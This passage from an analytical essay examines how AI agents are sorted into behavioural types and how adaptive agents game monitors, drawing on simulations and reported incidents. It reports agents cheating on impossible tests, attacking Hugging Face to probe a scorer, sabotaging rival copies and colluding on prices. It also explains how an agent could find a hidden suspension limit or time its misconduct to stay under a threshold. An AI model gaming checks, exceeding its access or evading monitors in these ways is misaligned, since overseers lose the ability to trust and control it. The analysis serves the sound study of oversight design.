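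The groups also overlap. Some converts reported the flaw and proposed repairs while exploiting it. One whistleblower guessed that the open problems were there to test whether agents would cheat, so its refusal is weaker evidence of how it would behave if it did not suspect a test.

The split has two possible explanations. Chance, persona and early experience may have made some copies into cheats and others into whistleblowers, in which case the label applies to the run. Or all the copies may have shared one disposition, such as "obey the rule unless others break it and profit", and differed only in what they had seen. tbreak reports that a similar split appeared in independent runs, which fits both explanations. Restarting one agent many times from the moment it first saw a fake proof would help to tell them apart. If it sometimes cheated and sometimes complained, chance would explain much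 of the split. Changing only its persona, or only what it had seen its peers do, would test the other causes.

### Who joined the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 a large number of OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs who took part. (METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and it had access to about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning.)

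OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, running on several models, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found and used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. The participation rate therefore depends on which agents one counts. At most a few percent of all the agents took part, but about 58 percent of those that ever used the board did. By the afternoon of 11 July, the vast majority of the agents then active on the board were taking part.

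Circumstances strongly influenced which agents ended up there. The agents that looked for a way to cheat usually had tasks that were impossible because of an error in the test, and they wanted to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. METR concludes that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Agents joined although they recognised that it was outside their assigned task. Some also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which a purely self-interested agent would have had little reason to do.

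Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, quotes an agent that used the conduct of others to justify continuing, with the words "peers doing it". But he adds that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the others may have had less influence than their numbers suggest. The way agents came to the board could also explain why he knew of no evidence that any of them had tried to report or stop the attack, whereas a quarter of the DeepMind agents protested. The DeepMind agents found the fake proofs in a library they were supposed to read, so honest agents could come across them while doing their work.

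The comparison has other limits. OpenAI's agents ran on different models from DeepMind's, and OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks. METR had to use AI systems that it describes as often unreliable for much of its reading, and its data missed a small part of the activity. The counts are good enough to show that participation varied with the situation, but not to estimate how often these models would participate elsewhere.

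### Company and setting

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents built on the same model often act alike. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents settled on the same strategy and then all defected together.

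This is compatible with the DeepMind result, because Anthropic attributes the agents' similarity to their similar contexts as well as their shared model. The DeepMind agents had different personas from the start, and their histories diverged as some found fake proofs and others kept working. A simulation that starts identical copies in identical positions may therefore understate how much they would vary in use.

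Anthropic also put agents with ordinary instructions into conflict. Three copies of one model each had to translate the same program into a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. All the models tested began to sabotage their rivals, for example by shutting down their processes and locking their accounts, though nobody had asked them to do harm. Judged by results, these agents were adversarial, but each was trying to finish its assigned job and might have seemed honest if the instructions had been compatible.

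The model still made a large difference to how the conflict ended. In 120 episodes per model, Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended. Some Mythos 5 agents locked the others out at first but later undid this and made peace, so a label based on the first hour would differ from one based on the fourth.

In a pricing game, the same company's agents colluded almost at once when they had a private channel, and agreed on minimum prices by round 3. Without one, they still matched one another's prices to the penny using only a public list. Cooperation made the agents harmful here, at least to their customers, so a high score for cooperation in one setting may be a warning sign in another.

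A simulated society shows how easily company and model become confused. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, describes five worlds that the company Emergence AI built, each with ten agents and planned to last 15 days. Four worlds used a single model and the fifth used a mixture:

| Model | Crimes | How long the world lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 15 days |
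| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 7 days |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 4 days |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 15 days |

The Grok and Gemini worlds each had about 46 crimes per day, although Gemini's total was far higher. GPT-5-mini's low crime count is weak evidence in its favor, since its agents neglected their own survival.

The Claude agents in the first world interacted only with other Claude agents, so their good record could come from the model, from their well-behaved neighbours, or from both. Comparing each model's behaviour in the mixed world with its behaviour among its own copies could separate these explanations. Angelo reports that the mixed world had the most disagreement, but gives no crime figures for the individual models in it. Each world was run only once, so chance could also account for part of the differences.

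### Types as probabilities

A defender of types can reply that none of this refutes them, because a type is a list of probabilities, one for each thing an agent might do in each situation. Gemini 2.5 Flash can then be one type that cooperates in long matches and defects in short ones, and a DeepMind agent can be one type that has a 17 percent chance of cheating after an initial refusal. Albrecht and Stone's definition already allows this, since it has a type give each action a probability based on the history so far.

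The reply is sound, and it removes the need to decide whether a convert was "really" honest. But it replaces one label with a large table of probabilities. Estimating one probability to within 10 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, can take up to 96 independent observations. A fingerprint with four situations would therefore need up to 384, if each situation came up equally often. Looking back two rounds instead of one raises the number of situations to 16 and the observations needed to 1,536. Looking back five rounds raises them to 1,024 and about 98,000.

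Some situations come up less often than others. In the shortest matches, GPT-4o-mini made 194 decisions, and only about six followed an exploitation. At that rate, it would have to make about 3,100 decisions to produce 96 that follow an exploitation. A researcher can collect these decisions faster by programming the opponent to defect, as long as the model does not treat the programmed opponent differently from a real one.

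Even large studies collect few decisions under each condition. Han and colleagues collected 40,000 decisions from each model, but spread them over 200 combinations of stakes, language and persona. Within each combination, an average of about 45 decisions follow each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, which is enough to estimate a probability only to within about 15 percentage points.

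Copies of one model add less information than their number suggests, because they tend to act alike. If the conduct of any two of 100 agents has a correlation of 0.1, the group gives only about as much information as nine independent agents for estimating an average. Ruling out rare misconduct takes even more testing. An agent that behaves well in 3,000 independent trials of one situation may still misbehave about once in 1,000. Evaluators may also have to repeat much of the work when the developer releases a new version, as the changes in OpenAI's and Google's models show.

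Researchers also have no agreed list of situations. Game theory treats a game with all its payoffs multiplied by ten as the same game, so a researcher who relied on it would have put both versions in one row of the table and missed Grok's change from mostly defecting to mostly cooperating. Adding a row for every feature that might matter avoids this mistake, but a table with enough rows can fit any past behaviour without predicting new behaviour.

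A short rule that covers many situations is easier to test. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, fits the rule of cooperating if another round is more likely than not. If the rule holds in matches that Payne and Alloui-Cros did not run, Gemini should mostly cooperate when the chance of ending is 40 percent and mostly defect when it is 60 percent.

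## Adaptive agents and the rules meant to catch them

Gemini 2.5 Flash had nothing to gain by hiding its rule from the people who measured it, but an agent that a monitor can suspend does. If the agent learns what the monitor looks for, it can change its behavior accordingly, and a description of its past behavior may no longer be accurate.

Researchers often call such an agent "adaptive", but the word has at least three senses:

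- An agent may react to events by a fixed rule. TIT FOR TAT changes its move whenever its opponent does, but its rule never changes.
- An agent may learn a better rule. A trader that tries several suppliers and drops the unreliable ones ends the year with a different buying rule from the one it started with.
- An agent may adjust to the classifier, meaning whatever procedure sorts agents into types or decides whom to punish. A student who hears that the exam never covers chapter 9, and so skips it, is adjusting to the exam.

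Albrecht and Stone note that the meaning of "changing behaviour" varies across the literature. Their example of an adaptive agent learns models of other agents and bases its decisions on those models. An agent that responds only to the latest event counts as fixed, even if its actions change often.

### Adaptation and motive

An agent with any motive can be adaptive in any of these senses, and learning can do some good. In a companion simulation by Aiersilan and Savitt, agents that could improve their quality after a rejection recovered much of the total payoff lost to charges for harm.

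Adjusting to the classifier can be innocent too. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that learns that children from homes with many books do better, and starts using the number of books in its admissions. Parents can then fill the attic with books that nobody reads. The paper calls this gaming, which it defines as using methods that bring an unintended advantage but are neither dishonest nor against the rules.

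An agent that behaves the same way under a new rule may be honest, or it may be unable to work out what the rule rewards. People also differ in how well they can adapt to a test. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of the SAT, an American admissions test, where access to preparation courses tends to vary with income and race. Two candidates may want a higher score equally, but only one may be able to pay for a course.

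### Is every adaptive agent still a type?

A defender of types can also count an adaptive agent as a type, again by describing it with a table that gives the probability of each action after each possible history. The table stays the same while the agent learns, because learning is part of how the agent responds to its history.

Counting each strategy as a separate type is correct, but it makes the list of types too long to learn from. A ten-round prisoner's dilemma, for example, has 2 to the power 1,023 strategies. Before the last round, the opponent may have played any of 512 sequences of nine moves, and each game shows the agent's reply to just one of them. An observer would need at least 512 games to see every last-round reply, and the agent would have to start each game with no memory of the others.

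If the agent remembers earlier games, all the games form one long history, and no history occurs twice. The observer can then predict the agent only by assuming that it treats similar histories alike. This assumption is often reasonable, but it is least safe with an agent that adjusts to the classifier. Two situations may look the same to the observer but differ in the one respect that matters to the agent, such as whether anyone will check the work.

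Sorting remains difficult even when the observer considers a shorter list of possibilities, such as only finite automata, which are simple machines with a limited number of internal states. Albrecht and Stone report that learning which automaton an agent follows is NP-complete, even approximately, so no known method is fast in every case. In 2018 they still listed agents' changing behaviour among the field's open problems.

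### SWARM's adaptive agents

Three of the agents that Aiersilan and Savitt describe are adaptive, each in a different way:

| Agent | What it does | Learns? | Adjusts to the classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive adversary | Behaves well after a suspension, then resumes its attack | No | Yes |
| Threshold dancer | Aims for a score just good enough to avoid suspension | No | Yes |
| Self-optimising agent | Keeps cutting its own costs | Yes | Unclear |

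The adaptive adversary can see part of the system's state, and after a suspension it behaves well just long enough for its soft label to recover. It responds to a fifth suspension the same way it did to the first. In the red-team scenario, two of these agents and two ordinary adversaries exploited four honest agents until all interaction stopped. The SWARM package page reports that the collapse in its demonstration run came at around epoch 12. The scenario has no matching run without the adaptive pair, so it can't show how much of the collapse came from adaptation.

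The self-optimising agent may have passed its pass-or-fail tests without taking them into account. If the tests didn't measure what it was cutting, it learned but did not adjust to the classifier.

One of the seven scenarios focuses on threshold dancers, placing three of them with two honest agents and three cautious reciprocators. Its total payoff, 354.80, was the highest of the seven. Toxicity was 0.353, compared with 0.300 in the baseline, and none of the five runs met the criteria for success. Aiersilan and Savitt conclude that a yes-or-no threshold creates a boundary that agents can exploit.

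Some of the high payoff comes from having eight agents instead of five, though the payoff per agent was still about 44, against 36 in the baseline. A more serious problem is that the preprint doesn't make clear which boundary the dancers were approaching. Its discussion puts the freeze threshold at a toxicity of about 0.35, but its configuration tables set the breaker in this scenario at 0.80. Under SWARM's scoring formula, even the worst possible work has a toxicity of 0.77, so an agent would stay under a 0.80 limit unless it also misused tools or put off its partners. When Aiersilan and Savitt varied the limit in another population, 0.65 and 0.80 gave identical results to the last published digit, so a limit that high may not have constrained any agents.

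The dancers' script doesn't fit the result either. It is designed to keep the soft label *p* just above the limit, but the breaker acts on toxicity, which is 1 − *p*. With a limit of 0.80, the dancers' toxicity would be just below 0.20, about the same as an honest agent's under the formula. Three such agents should have lowered the average toxicity. The program may do something more sensible than the published description. As published, the scenario shows that this population was more toxic than the baseline, but not that the threshold was the reason.

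### How much a limit lets through

The underlying worry is sound, and simple arithmetic shows it better than the scenario does. Suppose a system suspends an agent once its average toxicity exceeds *T*. If the agent's good interactions score *g* and its bad ones score *b*, the largest share of bad interactions it can get away with is

(*T* − *g*) / (*b* − *g*)

With scores of 0.2 and 0.8 and a limit of 0.35, a quarter of the agent's interactions can be bad (0.15/0.6). Lowering the limit to 0.25 cuts the share to one twelfth.

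The lower limit also catches more honest agents by chance. Suppose that an honest agent has a bad interaction 5 percent of the time by accident, and that the system averages over 20 interactions:

| Limit | Bad interactions allowed in 20 | Chance that the honest agent exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 5 | 0.03% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 26% |

At the lower limit, an agent that counts its bad interactions can always avoid suspension by stopping at one in every 20, the same average rate as the honest agent. The rule suspends only the honest agent, about a quarter of the time, because two or three of its accidents sometimes fall close together by chance.

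A longer record helps the honest agent, whose chance of exceeding the 0.25 limit falls to about 2.4 percent over 200 interactions. But a record that long also allows 16 bad interactions, and a patient agent can hold off and then commit them all in a row.

SWARM's own test of the breaker shows signs of the same problem. Reducing the limit from 0.35 to 0.20 cut the total payoff from 108.50 to 38.21. Toxicity rose from 0.300 to 0.335, although Aiersilan and Savitt write that such strict limits bring a minimal improvement in toxicity. They report an average label of 0.742 for honest agents, which is a toxicity of about 0.26, so a limit of 0.20 would suspend the typical honest agent too.

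### Rules that expect a reaction

If agents will react to a rule, its designer can take the reaction into account in advance. Hardt and colleagues model this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier *f*, which accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) every possible input. Contestant has a true input *x* and can change it to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*), and chooses the *y* that maximises

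*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*)

Contestant gains 2 by going from rejection to acceptance, so it changes its input only if it can reach an accepted one at a cost of less than 2. Jury wants its decisions to match the label that the correct classifier *h* assigns to the *original* input. The "strategic maximum" is the highest accuracy Jury can achieve when Contestant responds this way.

Suppose the school in the example wants to admit children whose homes had at least 100 books before families reacted to the rule, and each extra book costs a family 0.04. A published requirement of 100 would let in anyone who starts with 51 or more, since 49 books cost 1.96. A requirement of 149 would admit exactly the children the school wants, because a family with 100 books would buy another 49, while a family with 99 would have to spend exactly 2 and wouldn't bother.

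The school still sorts every family correctly, but many of the families it wanted all along now have to buy books they won't read. If a monitor's standards are set high enough to account for faking, an honest agent could likewise have to do extra work just to meet them.

The solution also works only if everyone faces the same costs. A richer family that pays only 0.02 per book can add 99 books, so it gets in with a starting collection of 50, while a poorer family that starts with 99 does not. For AI agents, the difficulty of faking a signal may depend mostly on skill, in which case the rule would favour capable deceivers over less capable honest agents. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) studies a designer who knows neither the agents' true features nor how hard it is for them to fake others, and who has to learn by publishing one rule after another. A designer of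 rules for AI agents would usually be in that position.

For some kinds of cost, Hardt and colleagues prove that Jury can get arbitrarily close to the strategic maximum with an efficient algorithm. The main case is a "separable" cost, of the form

*c*(*x*, *y*) = max{0, *c*₂(*y*) − *c*₁(*x*)}

The cost of buying books is separable, because it depends only on how many books a family starts with and how many it ends up with. When costs are separable, the best classifier is always a threshold. Adaptive agents exploit thresholds, but this one is set with their response in mind. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that separable costs seem unrealistic, because they make moving between any two inputs free in at least one direction. With general costs, even finding a classifier close to the best one is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026)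 therefore considers rules that are only locally optimal.

Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Changing a review can cost a spammer money, for example if it means removing the malware link that the review was posted to spread. Their classifier beat a standard one even when there was only a little gaming and their estimate of the costs was somewhat wrong. The reviews were real, but the researchers modelled how spammers would respond instead of observing it.

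Hardt and colleagues consider keeping the rule secret a fragile alternative, because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. An agent that didn't know a suspension limit between 0 and 1 could locate it to within 0.02 in six trials by halving the remaining range each time. Some of the trials would get it suspended, so secrecy works better where suspensions are long and new identities are hard to obtain. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) examines the case where the rule is secret and the agent being classified has to estimate it from data.

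In this model, "adaptive" is not a separate type because every contestant adapts. Contestants differ only in where they start and how hard it is for them to change. The model treats every change as cosmetic, so if an agent responded to a stricter rule by doing better work, Jury would still try to judge it by its old work and would count accepting it as a mistake.

### Retraining the rule

Designers often skip the modelling and update the rule whenever new data come in. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, work out when this succeeds. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. A bank that expects a customer to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

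Let *θ* stand for the settings of the predictive model and *D*(*θ*) for the distribution of cases that results from using it. The performative risk is the average loss ℓ on the cases that the model itself brings about:

PR(*θ*) = E[ℓ(*Z*; *θ*)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(*θ*)

A model is performatively optimal if it minimises this risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it generates, so retraining on that data would return the same model.

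The two can differ, as an adaptation of Perdomo and colleagues' coin-flip example shows. Suppose a customer's chance of default is 0.6 plus 0.2 times the bank's predicted chance. If the bank starts by predicting 0.5, it observes a default rate of 0.7. It retrains, predicts 0.7 and observes 0.74. The next rate is 0.748, and the process settles at 0.75, where the prediction equals the default rate.

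Yet a prediction of 0.83 would give a lower average squared error, 0.183 instead of 0.188. The prediction would be too high, since the true chance of default would be about 0.77, but it would make customers more likely to default and their behaviour easier to predict. A monitor that minimised only its own errors could likewise provoke the bad behaviour it was meant to catch, so a low error rate is not enough to show that a classifier of agents is doing good.

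Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges quickly to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and a small change to the model causes only a small change in the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. Stable models are also close to optimal ones under similar conditions, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable model can otherwise be far from optimal.

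Agents that watch the monitor can easily break the condition about small changes. Suppose a monitor can inspect only one of two kinds of task at a time, and each month it moves to the kind that drew more complaints the month before. An agent that always cheats on the kind not being inspected will keep the monitor switching between the two forever.

Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction. According to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), the main difference is that performative prediction makes assumptions about how smoothly the data respond to the model, not about what agents want. This helps when the agents' motives are unknown. However, the mapping *D* from model to data has to stay fixed, so that using the same model twice produces the same data. The theory therefore covers agents that adjust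 to the classifier, but not those that learn from its first use how to get round it and respond differently the second time.

### Cheating a trust system

Online markets provided an early test of these ideas because buyers use ratings to decide whom to trust. Developers had often evaluated trust systems against sellers who cheated at random. In *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, Kerr and Cohen (2009) instead used sellers who planned their honest and dishonest sales around the system, and found that these sellers could still cheat profitably.

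A typical trust score shows how. In a simulated market described by Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, a trader's reputation starts at 1 and changes after each trade:

new reputation = 0.9 × old reputation + 0.1 × outcome

The formula counts a completed trade as 1 and a defection as 0. If a trader cheats in every tenth trade, its score eventually cycles between about 0.85 and 0.94, so it always looks fairly reliable. The formula also ignores the size of a trade, so a trader that makes nine small honest sales and then commits one large theft gets the same score as if all ten trades had been the same size.

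Advisers, whose ratings of sellers help buyers choose, can cheat too. In a camouflage attack, an adviser rates honestly until people trust it and then lies. *Is It Harmful When Advisors Only Pretend to Be Honest?* (Wang et al., 2016) found that camouflage is far from the most harmful attack, and that ratings may still be useful even under the most harmful one. One reason camouflage does less harm is that the adviser has to give good information while it is building trust. Random lying can do more harm than constant lying, because a buyer who recognises a constant liar can reverse its yes-or-no ratings but can't learn anything from an adviser that lies at random half the time.

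### A market with revised saboteurs

Ng and Shen later revised their attackers in response to earlier failures. Eighteen agents, all running on the model DeepSeek-V3, each produce one of three goods at a cost of 1 per unit. They gain 3 from each unit they consume of the other two goods. They barter with their neighbours, and either side of a deal can take the other's goods and deliver nothing. They are prompted to care only about their own total payoff.

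The researchers ran the market for 200 rounds under eight sets of rules. They added saboteurs in stages, with 4 from round 51, 8 from round 101 and 16 from round 151. In these runs the saboteurs were simple programs that always defected. The table shows the average gain per honest agent over 50 rounds, before the first saboteur arrived and with all 16 present:

| Rules | No saboteurs | 16 saboteurs | Change | Total over 200 rounds |
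|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 407 | +13% | 1,556 |
| Network rewiring (agents can drop partners) | 339 | 336 | −1% | 1,352 |
| Governance (a regulator warns, fines and suspends) | 318 | 319 | 0% | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 318 | 283 | −11% | 1,209 |
| Contracts with penalties | 271 | 287 | +6% | 1,130 |
| Public reputation | 283 | 256 | −10% | 1,105 |
| Complaints to a judge | 206 | 189 | −8% | 852 |
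| Costly sanctions | 189 | 160 | −15% | 685 |

Mediation lets two traders hand a deal to a neutral program that carries it out, so neither can cheat. Mediation had the highest total, and Ng and Shen describe it as the only mechanism whose results improved as saboteurs arrived. Contracts also ended higher than they began, though they didn't improve at every stage. Much of the ranking was in place before any saboteur appeared. The judge and the sanctions did badly from the start, so their low totals mostly reflect the losses they caused honest agents.

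Ng and Shen then attacked the mediated market with saboteurs run by DeepSeek-V3, and rewrote their prompt five times:

| Version | Main change | Honest agents' total | Compared with simple saboteurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic instructions to sabotage | 1,773 | +14.0% |
| 2 | Generic false claims | 1,489 | −4.3% |
| 3 | False claims tied to real events | 1,452 | −6.7% |
| 4 | Targets well-connected traders | 1,519 | −2.4% |
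| 5 | Lies to both sides of a partnership | 1,519 | −2.4% |
| 6 | Claims about motives, plus bait offers | 1,350 | −13.3% |

The sixth version used lies that nobody could check. A saboteur would mention a real trade from the public record, then claim that the partner was saving its best prices for someone else. In rounds 51 to 100, trades between honest agents fell from 1,912 to 1,367. The market still didn't collapse, and honest agents continued to gain in every round.

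Each condition and each version had only one run, so chance could account for many of the differences. The first version of the prompt raised honest agents' gains by 14 percent, slightly more than the last version reduced them. Ng and Shen suggest that the early saboteurs helped by giving others more trading partners, but the increase could also reflect large variation between runs.

The saboteurs were adaptive in a limited sense, because Ng and Shen did the learning between runs and the prompt stayed fixed for all 200 rounds. The saboteurs also automatically defected on any deal they settled directly, so they could not earn a partner's trust and abuse it later, the tactic that defeats many trust systems.

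Ng and Shen tested only mediation against the revised saboteurs, so it is unknown how well the other seven sets of rules would have worked. Their claim that mediation is "adversarially robust" is also partly untested. They define this as keeping honest agents' gains positive under the strongest attack, relative to a market without the mechanism under the same attack, but they did not run version 6 against the market with communication only.

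### Audits, worst-case design and continuous scores

Random audits are useful against agents that adjust to the classifier, because an agent can't time its good behaviour to match an inspection it doesn't expect. If an audit checks a share *q* of interactions, cheating brings an extra gain *G*, and getting caught costs *F*, cheating doesn't pay when

*q* × *F* > *G*

With audits of 10 percent of interactions, the penalty has to be more than ten times the gain to deter cheating. The threshold dancer that cheats in a quarter of its interactions would be caught after about 40 interactions on average, regardless of its score.

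An audit has to establish what happened, so it needs better evidence than the score the agent is already manipulating. The penalty also has to matter to the agent. An adversary may accept it, and an agent that can return under a new name may escape it. Audits had almost no effect in SWARM, where toxicity was 0.299 without them and 0.300 when they covered half of all interactions. The scripted agents probably don't respond to penalties. Aiersilan and Savitt suggest that deterrence may already be at its maximum at low audit rates, but that can't explain why toxicity was no higher without audits.

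Worst-case design avoids the need to recognise types. Albrecht and Stone describe the "minimax" principle from early chess programs, which choose the move that does best against a perfect opponent. The opponent then cannot push the result below a guaranteed level, however it adapts. But the player gives up whatever it could have gained from opponents that are imperfect or not fully hostile. In the prisoner's dilemma, the worst-case choice is to defect every time. This guarantees at least 1 point a round, or 200 over 200 rounds, whereas two cooperators would get 600 each.

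Mediation harms honest traders much less, because it removes the chance to cheat on a deal without making them give up the deal. But the guarantee covers only actions the designer anticipated. Ng and Shen's most damaging saboteurs bypassed the mediator by using private messages, which it did not control.

Continuous scores, the remedy that Aiersilan and Savitt favour, remove the cutoff that threshold dancers exploit. Suppose that each bad interaction earns an agent 1 extra and raises its toxicity score from 0.2 to 0.8. If the suspension limit is an average score of 0.35, the agent can make a quarter of its interactions bad without penalty. If the system instead charges 2 for each unit of toxicity, every bad interaction adds 1.2 to the charge, which is more than the agent gains from it. However, honest agents are also charged 0.4 for each good interaction, because its score is still 0.2, unless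 the system refunds them somehow.

A continuous charge also gives an agent a reason to improve its score at every level, by whatever means is easiest. If the easiest way is to do better work, the charge has its intended effect, but SWARM's deceptive agent gets a good label without doing any useful work. Adding more measures may not help much. Aiersilan and Savitt write that four soft measures each detected the self-optimising agent "independently", but SWARM calculates all four from the same label *p*. An agent that learned to keep *p* steady while its work got worse would escape all four.

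## What simulations with scripted types can show

Hardly any agent in SWARM's main experiments could learn such a trick, because scripts fix their behavior. This is a problem for anyone using the results to choose rules. The economist Robert Lucas described the same problem in 1976, in a critique of the models governments used to plan economic policy.

Those models summarised how people had behaved, such as how much they saved or how unemployment moved with inflation. Lucas pointed out that people had behaved this way in response to the policies of the time. A new policy can change their behaviour, so the old equations may fail just when a government relies on them. For example, unemployment had tended to be lower when inflation was higher, so a government might try to create jobs by letting prices rise faster. But once workers and firms expect the higher inflation, they build it into wages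 and prices, and the extra jobs disappear.

A simulation that fixes each type's behavior has the same weakness. SWARM can calculate how a charge for harm changes an opportunist's income, but not whether the opportunist would start to work more carefully. To predict that, a researcher has to model what stays the same when the rule changes, usually the agent's aim and the actions open to it, and derive its behavior from them.

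Lucas's argument does not establish how large the response will be, and where the response is small, fixed behavior is a fair approximation. The response was large in Lei and colleagues' market, where sellers deceived much less often once they could offer warrants, whereas scripted sellers would have kept deceiving at the old rate.

### Charges for harm

Aiersilan and Savitt varied *ρ*, the share of the expected harm that counts against an agent's payoff, and recorded toxicity and welfare (the total of all agents' payoffs).

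| *ρ* | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3150 | 262.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.3150 | 229.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.3150 | 163.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.3150 | 97.32 |
| 0.7 | 0.3150 | 31.38 |
| 1.0 | 0.3150 | −67.51 |

Toxicity and its spread between runs are the same to four digits in every row, while welfare falls by almost exactly 33 for each 0.1 added to *ρ*. Aiersilan and Savitt used the same five random seeds throughout, so the agents evidently had the same interactions each time, and the program subtracted a larger charge as *ρ* rose.

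The welfare column can be worked out by hand. At a toxicity of 0.315, an average interaction has an expected harm of 0.63 and a surplus of 1.055, or 1.002 after a 5 percent tax. (This is the tax listed for the "misalignment sweep", the scenario whose published settings include a charge.) If both sides pay the charge, about 262 accepted interactions give a welfare of roughly 262 − 330*ρ*, which matches every row to within 1. The match is good evidence that this part of the program follows its published formulas, but the result is arithmetic and could not have come out any other way.

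At *ρ* = 1, each side pays for all the harm, so the agents together pay for it twice. Aiersilan and Savitt conclude from the negative welfare at this setting that charging for harm in full makes the market unsustainable, but the charges add up to the harm at *ρ* = 0.5, where welfare is still 97. Nobody in the simulation receives the money. If it went to those who suffer the harm, everyone's combined welfare would be about 97 for any *ρ* up to 0.5, because the agents behave the same way in each row.

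Aiersilan and Savitt accept in their discussion that the fall in welfare reflects scripts that cannot adapt. The preprint's abstract omits this qualification and presents the fall as a finding about charges.

### What adapted in the adaptive version

A companion experiment in Mesa, an agent-modelling library, combined the charge with an adaptive acceptance threshold. Toxicity fell by 34 percent, and welfare rose by 137 percent at *ρ* = 1.

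The threshold decides which proposals agents accept, so changing it can improve both toxicity and welfare without any agent behaving better. Suppose that 60 of 100 proposals have a label of 0.8 and the other 40 have a label of 0.5. If agents accept them all, toxicity is 0.32. If they reject the 40 worse ones, it falls to 0.20, or 38 percent lower, because SWARM counts only accepted interactions. With the baseline payoffs and the full harm deducted from each side's payoff, each of the better interactions adds 0.6 to welfare and each of the worse ones subtracts 1.5. Rejecting the worse ones therefore raises welfare from −24 to 36.

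Rejecting bad offers is a benefit if the labels are right. But only one side of the market is responding here, and proposers that wanted their offers accepted would have a reason to make those offers look better.

Aiersilan and Savitt describe a further step in which the proposers do respond. In their discussion they credit the recovery in welfare to learning agents that could improve their quality after a rejection, although in their table of results they credit it to the threshold and the charge. Either way, they designed the agents to respond to rejection by doing better work. An agent that could also inflate its engagement score might have found that easier than improving its work. The experiment therefore supports the claim that charges can work if agents respond to them honestly.

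The size of the effect is also hard to interpret. A rise of 137 percent means little if the starting value was negative, as it was at *ρ* = 1 in the main experiment. The reported effect size of 11.3 standard deviations is enormous by the standards of research on people, but it compares the change with the variation between runs, which may be tiny when the same scripts run again with different random numbers.

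### Did strict governance achieve nothing?

The preprint's most prominent result is that strict governance cut welfare by 40.2 percent without making the system safer. The figure compares two scenarios that differ in much more than their rules:

| | Baseline | Strict governance |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agents | 3 | 3 |
| Opportunistic agents | 1 | 2 |
| Deceptive agents | 1 | 1 |
| Adversarial agents | 0 | 1 |
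| Gain from a beneficial interaction | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Loss from a harmful interaction | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Harm to others | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Weight on reputation | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Transaction tax | None | 10% |
| Circuit breaker limit | None | 0.35 |
| Share of interactions audited | None | 25% |
| Reputation lost each epoch | None | 15% |
| Toxicity | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Welfare | 181.38 | 108.50 |

The strict scenario has an adversary and an extra opportunist, so without rules it would probably be more toxic than the baseline. Equal toxicity might therefore mean that the rules worked. The payoff changes could have raised or lowered welfare.

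Other figures in the preprint allow a better comparison. Aiersilan and Savitt varied the four rules one at a time. They evidently did this within the strict scenario, because the runs with that scenario's tax, breaker and audit settings each reproduce its results exactly.

| Change to the strict scenario | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.300 | 108.50 |
| No tax | 0.294 | 136.15 |
| No audits | 0.299 | 111.89 |
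| No loss of reputation over time | 0.292 | 117.72 |
| Breaker limit raised from 0.35 to 0.80 | 0.327 | 146.99 |

The tax, the audits and the loss of reputation all reduced welfare without improving safety. The circuit breaker did improve safety when its limit was lowered from 0.80, which probably never suspended anyone, to 0.35. Toxicity fell by 8 percent, though welfare also fell by 26 percent. The difference in toxicity is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the benefit may depend on the exact limit, because toxicity was back above 0.33 at limits of both 0.20 and 0.50.

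The claim that strict governance did not improve safety is therefore not true of every part of strict governance. The combined effect of all four rules is unknown without a run of the same seven agents with the same payoffs and no rules.

The developers later ran a study with that kind of design. According to SWARM's usage page, it tested seven mixes of agents with and without governance in 42 runs, which would allow three runs of each combination. Governance lowered toxicity at every adversarial share, by 0.071 on average, but still reduced welfare on balance. With no adversarial agents at all, it lowered toxicity by 0.066 and welfare by 57.6 percent, so most of the benefit did not depend on catching adversaries. These figures agree with the breaker results, but the page gives only a summary, so they are weaker evidence than that agreement might suggest. They too contradict the idea that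 governance does nothing for safety.

### The collapse at 50 percent

The same page divides the results of 11 scenarios into three regimes by the share of adversarial agents:

| Share of adversarial agents | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | Below 0.30 | Stable |
| 20–37.5% | 0.33–0.37 | Declining |
| 50% or more | About 0.30 | Zero by epochs 12–14 |

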